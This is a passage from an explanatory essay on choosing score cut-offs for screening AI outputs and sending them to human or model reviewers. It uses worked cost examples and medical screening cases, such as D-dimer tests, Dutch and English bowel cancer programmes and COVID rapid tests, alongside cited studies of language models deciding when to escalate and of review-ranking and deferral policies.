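| 1% | 1 | 90% | 90% | 1,080 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 64.8% | 98.5% | 151 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the cheapest policy misses about a third of the faults. Raising sensitivity back to 90% would catch another 2.5 faults per 10,000 outputs, worth $5,000, but would take about 860 more reviews, costing $17,000.

The upper edge of the band moves in the same way. With a perfect reviewer and a cost of $100 for blocking a sound output, it is an 80% probability of fault. Blocking an output without review then requires a likelihood ratio of 36 at a base rate of 10%, and about 4,000 at a base rate of 0.1%. In the bell-curve model, 45% of faulty outputs score high enough at the 10% base rate but only 2.5% do at 0.1%, so nearly every flagged output needs a reviewer when faults are rare.

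### The slope of the ROC curve

Medicine has used a graphical version of this rule since the 1970s. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) proposed using statistical decision theory to choose the cut-off for tests with a continuous scale of results. They and others used the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible cut-off (Metz 1979, *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*). A strict cut-off that flags almost nothing gives a point near the lower left corner. Loosening it moves the point towards the upper right, where the test flags almost everything.

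The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio of the score at that cut-off. Lowering the cut-off slightly adds a small share of the faulty cases and a small share of the sound ones to the flagged group, and the slope is the first share divided by the second. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, show that the average cost is lowest where

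slope = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of flagging a sound case / benefit of flagging a faulty one]

If a perfect reviewer checks every flagged output, flagging a sound output costs r and flagging a faulty one saves M − r. The ratio of cost to saving, r/(M − r), equals t/(1 − t) when t = r/M, so this is the same rule derived above.

The base rate changes the best point on the curve but, as Metz points out, not the curve itself. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives an example in which early detection of a slow-growing cancer adds half a year of life and a false alarm takes away a twentieth of a year. If 10% of the people screened have the cancer, the best point is where the curve's slope is 0.90, which gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 83%. If 1% have it, the best slope for the same test is 9.9, which gives a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity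 of 99%.

Metz and colleagues also note that the best cut-off for a screening test depends on whether there is a follow-up test. In our running example, a screen that blocks outputs on its own has a threshold of 4.8%. At a base rate of 1%, this threshold requires a slope of about 5, which gives a sensitivity of 74% in the bell-curve model. With a perfect reviewer checking the outputs it flags, the required slope falls to 1 and the sensitivity rises to 90%. A team that adds reviewers to an existing filter without changing the cut-off therefore gets less benefit from them than it could.

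Manufacturers often set a single cut-off for a test worldwide. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) compares two blood tests for latent tuberculosis whose accuracy differs mainly because their makers chose different cut-offs. One has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99%, the other 88% and 86%. Switching to the more sensitive test produces 37.7 extra false alarms for each extra infection found in the United States, where about 5% of people are infected, but only 1.5 in the Ivory Coast, where 55% are. The switch is therefore worthwhile in the United States only if missing an infection is at least 38 times as bad as a false alarm.

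### A test set with too many faults

Faults are scarce in real traffic, so developers often build test sets in which they are common, as McKenzie and colleagues did. A score that gives accurate probabilities on such a set overstates them in real use. To correct it, we divide out the odds of a fault in the test set and multiply by the odds in the traffic:

corrected odds = stated odds × [p/(1 − p)] / [p′/(1 − p′)]

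where p′ is the share of faults in the test set and p is the share in the traffic. If the test set is half faulty and 1% of the traffic is, a stated probability of 50% becomes 1%, 90% becomes 8.3%, and 99% becomes 50%.

For a threshold of 1%, the correct cut-off on the uncorrected score is therefore 50%. In the bell-curve model, a designer who uses 1% instead will send about 7,000 of every 10,000 outputs to review. Those reviews cost about $140,000, while the correct cut-off costs $41,600, including the cost of missed faults.

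The opposite mistake can be more expensive. Suppose a team tunes its cut-off for a base rate of 0.1%, and faults then rise to 10%, perhaps because a new version of the model has a defect. The old cut-off still misses 35% of faults, which is now 352 per 10,000 outputs. The total cost is about $720,000, compared with $112,000 for the right cut-off and $200,000 for reviewing everything. When missed faults are the more expensive error, overestimating the base rate is safer than underestimating it.

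The correction works only if the test set and real traffic differ in base rate alone. Metz warns that the ROC curve can change with the mix of early and advanced disease among the patients tested, because early disease may be harder to detect. Similarly, a screen evaluated on a test set full of blatant AI faults may detect fewer of the subtle faults in real traffic, and correcting the base rate will not improve its ability to find them.

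### How D-dimer cut-offs follow the risk of a lung clot

Doctors who suspect a clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) already adjust a test's cut-off to the patient's prior risk. They first rate that risk as low, moderate or high from symptoms and history, then use the D-dimer blood test to decide who needs a scan. The standard cut-off is 500 nanograms per millilitre. Kearon, de Wit and Parpia (2019), in *Diagnosis of pulmonary embolism with d-dimer adjusted to clinical probability*, tested a rule called PEGeD on 2,017 people. The rule ruled out a clot at D-dimer levels below 1,000 in low-risk patients, but only below 500 in moderate-risk patients.

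*Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism*, a review of such trials, reports that the rule reduced the share of patients who had a CT scan by 17.6 percentage points compared with a conventional strategy. The rate of clots over the next three months was 0.05%.

Roy, Friou and colleagues (2021) show the arithmetic behind a similar rule in *Derivation and Validation of a 4-Level Clinical Pretest Probability Score*. They accepted a risk of at most 2% after a negative test. A result below 1,000 has a likelihood ratio of 0.08, so it can bring a patient's risk under 2% if the prior risk is no more than 20%. A result below a stricter cut-off (500 for patients under 50, rising with age) has a likelihood ratio of 0.01, which is enough to do the same for prior risks up to about 65%.

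This calculation has a weakness, because the ratio of 0.08 is an average over every result below 1,000, and a result of 900 is much weaker evidence against a clot than a result of 100. The review also describes a later check of PEGeD on 3,302 patients. The rule would have cleared 1,621 of them without a scan, and 38 of those (2.3%) had a clot. Of these 38, 36 were among the 414 patients whose results fell between the age-adjusted cut-off and 1,000. The risk in that group was therefore 8.7%, compared with about 0.2% among the other patients cleared.

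By the slope rule, which concerns the cases right at the cut-off, 1,000 is too high for anyone who wants to keep the risk under 2%. Roy and colleagues applied both strategies retrospectively to two other groups of patients. PEGeD would have avoided 241 scans and missed 8 more clots in one group, and avoided 242 scans and missed 11 more clots in the other. That is 22 to 30 scans saved per missed clot, while a 2% limit requires at least 50. The comparison is rough, because the two strategies also rate clinical risk differently. Similarly, a low average fault rate among the AI outputs that pass can hide a much higher rate among those just below the cut-off.

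### When stated probabilities are wrong

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a screen gives a group of outputs a fault probability of 2%, about 2% of them should turn out to be faulty. The threshold formulas depend on calibration because they compare the stated probability directly with a ratio of costs.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that a constant bias in the stated probabilities raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. By their formula, the extra cost from a small bias is roughly proportional to its square, because a larger bias misdirects more outputs and makes each mistake cost more. Even a small bias matters when the threshold is low. If t is 1% and a screen overstates every fault probability by one percentage point, every output goes to review. If it understates them by one point,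 outputs with fault probabilities of up to 2% pass without review.

The usual way to correct unreliable scores is to collect outputs whose true status is known and fit a curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, did this with 100 labelled answers for a small language model that passes doubtful questions to a larger one.

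A single curve or cut-off can still be right on average but wrong for particular groups. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, studied a cheap classifier that sorts news articles in 16 African languages by topic and tweets in 14 by sentiment. They wanted at most 10% of all texts to get a wrong automatic label, with a person handling the doubtful ones. They set the cut-off so that the classifier gave the correct label at least that probability in 90% of texts with known labels. A new text gets an automatic label only if exactly one label reaches the cut-off.

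Vangala and Navya set one cut-off for all languages together. The correct label met it in 90% of texts overall, as intended, but in only 77.5% of Somali news articles. Automatic labels on Somali articles were right 79.5% of the time. Results were worst for tweets in Oromo and Tigrinya, which were not in the classifier's training data. The classifier still labelled 9.3% of the Oromo tweets and 16.8% of the Tigrinya tweets automatically, and only about a third of those labels were right, the same as guessing among three options.

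Separate cut-offs brought every language to between 89.1% and 91.0%. The share of Somali articles sent to a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%, and automatic labels on the rest were right 94.4% of the time. Across all languages, the share of news articles sent to a person rose from 6.6% to 10.1%, and the share of tweets fell from 59.4% to 58.4%. So most of the improvement on tweets came from moving reviewers to the languages where the classifier was weak.

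This result is compatible with a single threshold probability, t, which should be the same in every language if errors and reviews cost the same. The cut-offs on the score differ because a score of 0.8 corresponds to a different probability of error in Nigerian Pidgin than in Somali. Holding every language to the same error ceiling is a different goal from minimizing total cost, and it may require expensive reviews in the hardest languages. To minimize total cost, a team should calibrate the score separately for each language and then apply the same t to all of them.

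Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 labelled texts per language were enough, provided they resembled the texts the system would later handle. The figure for Moroccan Arabic was 79.8% when they set the cut-offs on one official portion of the tweet data and tested them on another, but it went back to 90% when they mixed the two portions and split them at random.

### Can a language model apply the threshold itself?

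Many AI agents have no separate screen, and the model itself decides when to ask a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models make this decision. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. Each case came with a statement of how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind, for example 91%. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human.

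The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two OpenAI models from the same family. The threshold formula implies that GPT-5-mini behaves as if an error were about twice as bad as a review, and GPT-5-nano as if it were eleven times as bad. Two other models escalated more than half the time even at the highest accuracies. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold.

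Next, the researchers told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, so escalating was the correct choice whenever accuracy was below 75%. They also varied whether the models reasoned at length before deciding. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extended reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
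| Extended reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Only the combination helped the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Even with both, the models often got a one-line calculation wrong when they had all the numbers they needed. None of the eight models is among today's leading ones, which would probably do better at the arithmetic.

The researchers also corrected the arithmetic by training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of calculating the expected cost of an error from the stated accuracy and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on film preferences, which were not in its training examples. But when the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model used its own estimate, usually between 75% and 85%, and reasoned correctly from that. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it was then right only 48% to 68% of the time. A reliable probability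 is still hard to get. Without a stated accuracy, most of the eight models overestimated how accurate they were. GPT-5-mini's average estimate, 80%, was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for particular kinds of case were as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

### A better ranking with a higher cost

One way to improve a poor score is to train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tried this on a classifier that uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day costs as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. With a perfect reviewer, the review band runs from a 1% to a 67% predicted chance of a warm day.

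Their error predictor combined six kinds of signal, including the classifier's confidence, the disagreement among its component models, and how unusual the day's data were. It ranked the classifier's errors slightly better than confidence alone did. The chance that it rated a randomly chosen wrong prediction as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one was 88.9%, compared with 86.9% for confidence. Yet it led to a higher cost:

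| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule on the classifier's own confidence | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| Learned error predictor | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| No review, cut-off adjusted for costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1 |

Yu and colleagues trace the problem to the 1% threshold. When the classifier predicts a cool day, the error predictor has to distinguish risks just above 1% from those just below it, but it was trained on only 1,195 days. The classifier was wrong on about 98 of those days (8.2%). The ranking measure gives no extra weight to scores near the threshold.

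The error predictor was much more useful when the classifier's confidence was badly calibrated. With a deliberately overconfident classifier, it reduced the cost from 1.478 to 0.566. It beat raw confidence on six of 12 ordinary classifiers. A simpler method, which only recalibrated the confidence separately for predicted warm and cool days, also beat raw confidence on six. The average difference between these two methods was 0.008 reviews a day, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent benefit of the extra signals therefore probably came from recalibration.

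When Yu and colleagues moved the system to ten other river stations, the classifier was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, and no method could rank the errors reliably. Several stations had no warm days in the season, so the base rate had changed along with the data. Chow's rule sent at most 36% of days to review and was never the cheapest policy. A separate check for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station, so a person would have had to review all of them. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight stations, assuming a perfect reviewer with unlimited time. The study used hypothetical costs and reviewers and covered only one prediction task.

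### Comparing deferral with chance

Deferring cases at random also improves accuracy if the reviewer is better than the first stage. A team that defers a random half of its cases gets half the benefit of reviewing everything, for half the review cost. On a graph of accuracy against cost, random deferral is a straight line from the first stage to the reviewer. Fanconi and van der Schaar use this line as their baseline, and a score helps only if it gives higher accuracy than the line at the same cost.

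Tariq and Guinan (2026), in *Routing Beyond Task Categories*, made a similar comparison on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions. Haiku 5.5, a cheap model from Anthropic, first answered each of 144 new questions. They then used a deferral policy, fitted to 120 earlier questions, to decide from the question and features of Haiku's answer whether to call a second model. The budget was $0.678 per 1,000 questions.

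| Policy | Correct answers out of 144 | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 85 | $0.637 |
| Learned deferral | 87 | $0.649 |
| Random escalation of non-answers, same cost | 86.14 (expected) | $0.649 |
| Random escalation of non-answers, full budget | 88.94 (expected) | $0.678 |
| Escalation of every non-answer | 92 | $0.710 |

A non-answer is a refusal, an abstention or a response without a usable choice. At the same cost, the learned policy beat escalating non-answers at random by less than one question. It called the second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, only four times, each time after a non-answer. Haiku got 59 questions wrong, with 16 non-answers and 43 ordinary wrong answers. The learned score flagged none of those 43, which are the errors such a score is meant to find.

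Escalating every non-answer was the simplest rule and gave the most correct answers, but it exceeded the budget. Since a non-answer always counts as wrong, this rule never sends a correct answer to the second model. It gained seven correct answers for about 0.15 cents each, so by the cost formula it is the better policy for anyone who values a correct answer at more than that, even though a fixed budget can rule it out.

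The gain also depends on how often the second model is right when the first is wrong. In a later check with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each model answered 30 of 40 questions correctly, and both missed seven of the same questions. Even a score that always picked the right model would have given only 33 correct answers. The policies Tariq and Guinan tested gave 30, the same as either model alone.

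### How good does the score have to be?

When the base rate is far from t, only strong evidence can move an output across the threshold. At a base rate of 0.1%, even outputs flagged by the earlier screen, which has 90% sensitivity and specificity, are not worth reviewing. If the screen only flags or clears outputs, the cheapest policy is to pass everything, which costs $20,000 per 10,000 outputs. If the same screen provides its full score, as in the bell-curve model, a stricter cut-off lowers the cost to about $10,100. A designer should therefore keep the raw score instead of reducing it to a yes or no too early.

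The score must also be well calibrated near the threshold, and checking this takes many labelled outputs when t is low. Among 1,000 outputs that score close to the threshold, a fault rate of 1% produces about 10 faults and a rate of 2% about 20, which is usually enough to tell the rates apart. Among 100 outputs, the expected counts are one and two, which are too close to distinguish reliably. Vangala and Navya could use only 100 to 200 labels per language because they tolerated errors in 10% of texts. To estimate a 1% rate with the same relative precision, a team needs about ten times as many labels.

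Until a team has that many labels, a simple rule is better, such as escalating refusals or the outputs in which the model has the least confidence. A learned score should replace the rule only after it has had a lower total cost on recent traffic that the team did not use to build it. The river study shows why a better ranking is not enough evidence, and the biology study shows why the comparison should include random escalation at the same cost.

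## What changes when there are too few reviewers?

The threshold formulas assume that a team can buy as many reviews as it wants at a price r, which is rarely true of expert review. If 1,080 outputs qualify for review under the formulas but the reviewers only have time for 270, the team needs a rule for choosing which ones to review.

### A price for scarce reviews

The expected saving from a review is the cost of passing or blocking the output without review, whichever is lower, minus the cost with a review. When review time is limited, a team should divide each saving by the time the review takes, rank the outputs by the result, and work down the list until the time runs out or the savings reach zero. Suppose checking a long report takes an hour and saves $300 on average, while checking a small code change takes ten minutes and saves $100. Checking six code changes would save $600 in the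 same hour, so they should come first.

If all reviews take equally long, let λ be the saving, after the review fee r, from the last output that the reviewers reach. Every output they review saves at least λ after the fee, and every output they skip would save at most λ. A team with unlimited reviews at a price of r + λ would choose the same outputs, so the formulas for the review band still work with r + λ in place of r. We call λ the capacity price, and economists call it a shadow price. It is zero when reviewers have time to spare.

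The table applies this to the earlier 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. It uses the bell-curve scores and assumes a perfect reviewer. A review costs $20 and a missed fault costs $2,000. Unreviewed outputs always pass.

| Reviews available | Faults caught | Fault probability of the last output reviewed | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 | 90 | 1.0% | $0 |
| 540 | 81 | 2.7% | $35 |
| 270 | 70 | 6.7% | $115 |
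| 135 | 56 | 15% | $288 |

The first 135 reviews catch 56 faults, and the last 540 catch only nine, because reviewers take the most valuable cases first. Yu and colleagues prove that returns diminish in this way whenever a team ranks cases by their true expected savings.

The capacity price also shows how much an extra review is worth. With 270 reviews available, one more is worth up to $135, so paying reviewers several times their normal rate for overtime would still save money. Producing more outputs has the same effect as losing reviewers. If the system starts producing 20,000 outputs a day and the team still does 1,080 reviews, there are 540 reviews for every 10,000 outputs, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 19%.

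Ranking by fault probability is correct in this example only because unreviewed outputs pass. If the system can also block an output, at the earlier cost of $100 for a sound one, a review saves the most when the fault probability is at the 4.8% threshold. When reviewers are scarce, outputs at both ends of the review band therefore go unreviewed. With 270 reviews, the band runs from about 4.2% to 17%, and λ is about $63. The system blocks the 124 outputs above the band without a review, and the total cost is about $60,000. If reviewers took the 270 most suspicious outputs instead, and the system passed or blocked each of the others, whichever was cheaper, the total would be about $64,500.

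### A different kind of screen

A shortage of reviewers can also change which screen a team should use. Bouttell and Hawkins show this with a simple model of COVID-19 testing, in which a rapid test decides who gets a laboratory test. They compared a real rapid test, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95.9%, with a hypothetical one that has a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 50%. They assumed that 5% of people are infected and that the laboratory test is always right.

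| | Specific test (Se 50%, Sp 95.9%) | Sensitive test (Se 95.9%, Sp 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who test positive | 6.4% | 52.2% |
| Positives who are infected | 39.1% | 9.2% |
| If laboratory tests are scarce: people screened per laboratory test | 15.6 | 1.9 |
| If scarce: growth in effective coverage | 7.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| If plentiful: laboratory tests avoided | 93.6% | 47.7% |
| If plentiful: missed infections, as a share of everyone screened | 2.5% | 0.2% |

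Effective coverage is the factor by which laboratory capacity would have to grow to find as many infections without the rapid test. For example, a laboratory that can run 1,000 tests finds 50 infections if it tests people at random. If the specific test screens people first, about 15,600 must take it to produce 1,000 positives, and the laboratory confirms 391 infections. The rapid test misses another 391 in this group, but without it the laboratory would have found only 50 of the 782.

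If the laboratory could test all 15,600 people, it would find all 782 cases. Screening first with a rapid test that misses half of them would then do real damage, while the sensitive test would miss only about 32. The sensitive test is therefore the safer first stage when laboratory tests are plentiful, although it avoids far fewer of those tests.

Screening multiplies effective coverage by the positive predictive value divided by the base rate. When faults are rare, this multiplier is close to the likelihood ratio of a positive result, which is 12.2 for the specific test and 1.9 for the sensitive one. A team that can review very few outputs should therefore choose the screen with the highest likelihood ratio, even if it misses many faults. The gain shrinks as faults become more common, and at a base rate of 20% the specific test expands coverage only 3.8-fold.

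With the same figures, the better rapid test depends on how many laboratory tests are available. Among 10,000 people, 500 of them infected, the specific test flags about 640 and can lead to at most 250 confirmed infections. The sensitive test can lead to 480, but finding them all takes more than 5,200 laboratory tests. If the laboratory tests only people with a positive rapid test, the specific test leads to more confirmed infections up to a capacity of about 2,700 laboratory tests, and the sensitive test leads to more above that.

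Britain's medicines regulator wanted rapid tests for this purpose to have 97% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which manufacturers failed to reach. Bouttell and Hawkins argue that weaker tests could have helped find more infections while laboratory capacity was short. Their model leaves out the cost of the rapid tests and the possibility that people with a false negative result become less careful. It also assumes an unlimited supply of people to screen.

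There are usually many unreviewed AI outputs, and screening another one costs little. A team often does not need a second screen either, because the same score behaves like the specific test at a high cut-off and like the sensitive test at a low one. Bowel cancer programmes have adjusted their cut-offs in this way.

### How the Netherlands ran out of colonoscopies

When the Dutch bowel cancer programme began in 2014, it referred people for a colonoscopy if their stool contained at least 15 micrograms of haemoglobin, a blood protein, per gram. More people took part than in the pilot studies, more of them tested positive, and a smaller share of those who did had cancer or advanced polyps. Hospitals soon had more referrals than they could handle, so the programme raised the cut-off to 47 micrograms halfway through the year.

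Kooyker, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020), in *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program*, compared people screened before and after the change. Both groups took a second test two years later, with a cut-off of 47. The results per 1,000 participants were:

| | First cut-off 15 | First cut-off 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests, first round | 101 | 63 |
| People with cancer or advanced polyps found, first round | 43.3 | 31.5 |
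| People with cancer or advanced polyps found, second round | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Total over both rounds | 52.6 | 45.6 |
| People with cancer found, both rounds | 7.5 | 6.9 |

In the first round, doctors found cancer or advanced polyps in 43% of people with a positive test at the lower cut-off and in 50% at the higher one. The lower cut-off produced 38 more positive tests per 1,000 participants, and about 12 more people with cancer or advanced polyps. So the referrals the programme gave up were less likely to reveal cancer or advanced polyps than those it kept, but nearly a third would have done so.

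The second round recovered about 40% of the difference. The remaining difference in cancers was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in cancers and advanced polyps combined remained after adjustment for age. These totals include only what screening found, so they exclude interval cancers, those diagnosed between rounds.

The people who had narrowly avoided referral were at particularly high risk. Of those whose first result was between 15 and 47, 12% were found to have cancer or advanced polyps in the second round, compared with 1.5% of everyone who had faced the higher cut-off both times. Under the ranking rule, they should have been the first to get any colonoscopies that became available before the second round. An AI output that narrowly passes may never get a second test. A team that raises its cut-off during a shortage should therefore keep the scores of the outputs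 it lets through, and review the highest-scoring ones when reviewers have time.

### What another colonoscopy is worth in England

England has used a cut-off of 120 since it adopted this stool test in 2019. Its screening advisers recommended 20, and ministers agreed that the cut-off should come down. The programme is now moving to 80, the level Scotland has always used. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented in line with UK NSC* (2026), the change will take until March 2028 so that screening centres can recruit staff and keep waiting times acceptable. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* puts the increase in screening colonoscopies at 35%.

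The advice came from a model at the University of Sheffield. Whyte, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Optimising Bowel Cancer Screening*, calculated the most cost-effective programme for each number of colonoscopies that the health service could provide in a year:

| Colonoscopies a year | Best cut-off | Ages | Test every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 161 | 51–65 | 2 years |
| 70,000 | 153 | 50–70 | 2 years |
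| 90,000 | 124 | 50–74 | 2 years |
| 110,000 | 90 | 50–74 | 2 years |
| 130,000 | 70 | 50–74 | 2 years |
| No limit | 20 | 50–74 | 1 year |

The best cut-off differs eightfold between the first row and the last because of the supply of colonoscopies alone, since the test, the disease and the value placed on health are the same in both.

The model's results also give a rough value for λ. Whyte and colleagues valued a year of healthy life at £20,000 and subtracted all costs, including the £518 to £600 for each colonoscopy. Expanding from 50,000 to 70,000 colonoscopies raises the net benefit from £441 million to £546 million, an increase of about £5,200 for each extra colonoscopy. Between 100,000 and 125,000, each extra one adds about £3,000. These values are approximate because the calculation divides the lifetime benefit for one generation by the number of colonoscopies in the programme's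 first year. Even so, at the lower capacity, the net benefit given up by using a colonoscopy is about ten times the price of the procedure.

Such a high λ is a strong reason to train more staff, but training is slow. A specialist commenting on the report in 2018 wrote that doctors and nurses must have done at least 1,000 colonoscopies before they can work in the programme, and that trainees do about 50 a year.

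Whyte and colleagues also compared ways of using the same 50,000 colonoscopies. A test every two years with a cut-off of 161 produced a net benefit of £441 million, while a test every six years with a cut-off of 70 produced £401 million. When screening is cheap and review is scarce, frequent screening with a strict cut-off can be better than infrequent screening with a lenient one.

### The yield of the additional cases

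In *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*, the Sheffield group (Whyte and Sun, 2025) estimates that if the cut-off fell from 120 to 80, 28,341 more people a year would have a follow-up examination and doctors would find 663 more cancers. That is one cancer for every 43 additional people examined, compared with one for every 12 at the cut-off of 120. The additional examinations would also find 2,017 more people with high-risk polyps and cause about 49 more bleeds and perforations.

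At a cut-off of 80, doctors would still find one cancer for every 15 people examined, but as with the D-dimer test, this average doesn't show the yield near the cut-off. The table therefore shows the yield of only the additional cases at each step. The last column adds the value of the health gained, again at £20,000 a year, to the savings on cancer treatment, and divides the sum by the number of additional people examined. It does not subtract the cost of examining them.

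| Change in cut-off | Additional people examined per additional cancer found | Benefit per additional person examined |
|---|---|---|
| 120 to 80 | 43 | £3,600 |
| 80 to 60 | 76 | £3,000 |
| 60 to 40 | 13 | £2,300 |
| 40 to 20 | 93 | £1,400 |

A programme that stops at 80 gives up examinations worth about £3,000 each. If it is making the best use of its capacity, r + λ must be about £3,000. The procedure cost, r, is about £600, so λ is about £2,400. Without a shortage, even the last step would be worth taking, because each examination it adds is worth £1,400, which is still more than a colonoscopy costs. This is consistent with the advisers' choice of 20.

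These figures are less precise than they look, because the benefits come from a programme that has run for decades, while the numbers of people examined are for 2025. Some people also need more than one examination, which would raise r and lower λ.

A more obvious problem is that the estimates in the column for cancers imply that people with scores between 40 and 60 are more likely to have cancer than people with scores between 80 and 120. This is probably due to chance, because the estimates come from a pilot study that found only 73 cancers. The last column is smoother because it comes from a separate model that fits curves to the pilot data. An AI team will face the same difficulty, because the outputs just below its cut-off determine λ and its reviewers have not examined them.

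Besides screening, hospitals need colonoscopies for patients with symptoms and for people who have had polyps removed. Whyte and Sun recommend comparing all three uses by the net benefit per additional colonoscopy, which is λ. If λ is £5,000 for patients with symptoms and £2,400 for screening, a hospital should move colonoscopies from screening to those patients until the two values are equal. Similarly, if the same security engineers review AI-written code and investigate break-ins, both tasks should use the same λ.

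### Ranking outputs by what a review can change

Some faults are easy to spot but hard to correct. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that a team with a fixed review budget should take this into account. They score each AI answer by multiplying its risk of being wrong, how easily a reviewer could repair it, and how serious the error would be, then dividing by the cost of the review.

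The test of this ranking used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were correct, and half contained planted errors such as a changed number or an exaggerated claim. Reviewers could check 20% of the answers, or 144. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. We can learn little about the two methods from this near-tie, because even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the 360 wrong answers unreviewed. Both rankings had filled almost the whole queue with wrong answers.

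The two rankings differed in which wrong answers they selected for review. Park and colleagues counted an answer as repaired only if a fixed rule could correct it from the available evidence. By this measure, ranking by risk led to about 43 repairs and ranking by review value led to about 102. Ranking by review value put 93% of the changed numbers in the queue, but none of the answers that exaggerated the scope of a claim.

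The result depends on what a reviewer can do. For an output that would otherwise pass, and a reviewer who never blocks sound outputs, the expected saving from a review is

π × Se × M − r

This resembles the score of Park and colleagues, with Se as the share of faults that the reviewer corrects. But a reviewer who recognises an exaggerated claim can often block the answer without repairing it, and their measure doesn't count that. If blocking is enough, the severity of the reviewed errors matters more than whether they can be repaired. When the researchers weighted errors by severity, ranking by risk did better. It left 55% of the weighted total unreviewed, compared with 67% for ranking by review value.

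The researchers also chose the repairability and severity scores themselves. For example, they set repairability at 1 for a changed number and 0.09 for an exaggerated scope. When they raised both components behind the repairability scores by 0.2, the advantage in repairs disappeared. Ranking by expected saving is sound in principle, but a team should estimate repairability and severity from its own records of what reviewers did with each kind of fault. Until it has those records, ranking by risk multiplied by the cost of a miss is a reasonable start for outputs that would otherwise pass.

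When review times differ, ranking by saving per hour can also leave time at the end of the day that is too short for any remaining case. Park and colleagues note that finding the exact best set of cases is then a knapsack problem, a standard problem of packing items of different sizes into a limited space. With hundreds of short reviews a day, the loss from the simple ranking is small.

### Waiting costs money before capacity runs out

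So far, a reviewer has either had time for a case or not. In practice, cases arrive irregularly and wait in a queue. Suppose that outputs reach one reviewer at random times and that reviews take ten minutes on average, with a wide spread. The standard formula from queueing theory gives an average wait of

10 minutes × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. The wait is 40 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 90 minutes at 90%, and more than three hours at 95%. A team that sets its cut-off to keep reviewers fully occupied will therefore create very long delays.

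Each additional case also delays the cases behind it. In the same model, one more case adds 10/(1 − ρ)² minutes to the total time that outputs spend waiting or under review. At 90% utilization, this is 1,000 minutes, of which 100 are the new case's own. If each minute of delay to an output costs its user ten cents, the new case imposes $90 of delay on others, compared with $20 at 80% utilization. This is also a capacity price, and it applies even while the reviewer still has free time. A team should add it to r when setting the cut-off, along with the cost of the case's own delay.

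The best cut-off changes during the day with the length of the queue. When many cases are waiting, only those with large expected savings should be added, but when the reviewer is idle, cases that would normally pass without review are worth checking. A fixed cut-off also depends on a forecast of how many cases it will flag. The Dutch programme had to abandon its first cut-off within months because the forecast was wrong. If cases are reviewed in order of arrival, a long run of minor ones can delay a serious one.

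The team also has to decide what happens to an output while it waits for review. A programming agent that needs approval for a command may have to stop work, so every minute of waiting delays its task. A published answer can stay online, but a faulty one may do harm in the meantime. If the queue is so long that an output can't wait, the system should decide without a reviewer, using the 4.8% threshold. Asking reviewers to work faster instead can raise their miss rate.

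### Can model reviewers end the shortage?

A company that uses a language model as its reviewer can buy more reviews within minutes, whereas a health service needs years to train more colonoscopists. For a language-model review stage, such as Claude Code's second stage, λ is close to zero as long as the company can get enough computing power.

When reviews get cheaper, the review band widens by much less than the price falls. At $20 a review, the earlier reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity had a band from 1.6% to 15%. If a model with the same accuracy costs ten cents a review, the band runs from 0.3% to 19%. The price has fallen 200-fold, but the lower edge has fallen only fivefold, because nearly all of the remaining cost comes from sound outputs that the model wrongly blocks. The upper edge barely moves because the model still misses a fifth of the faults, so at this point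 better accuracy is worth more than a lower price.

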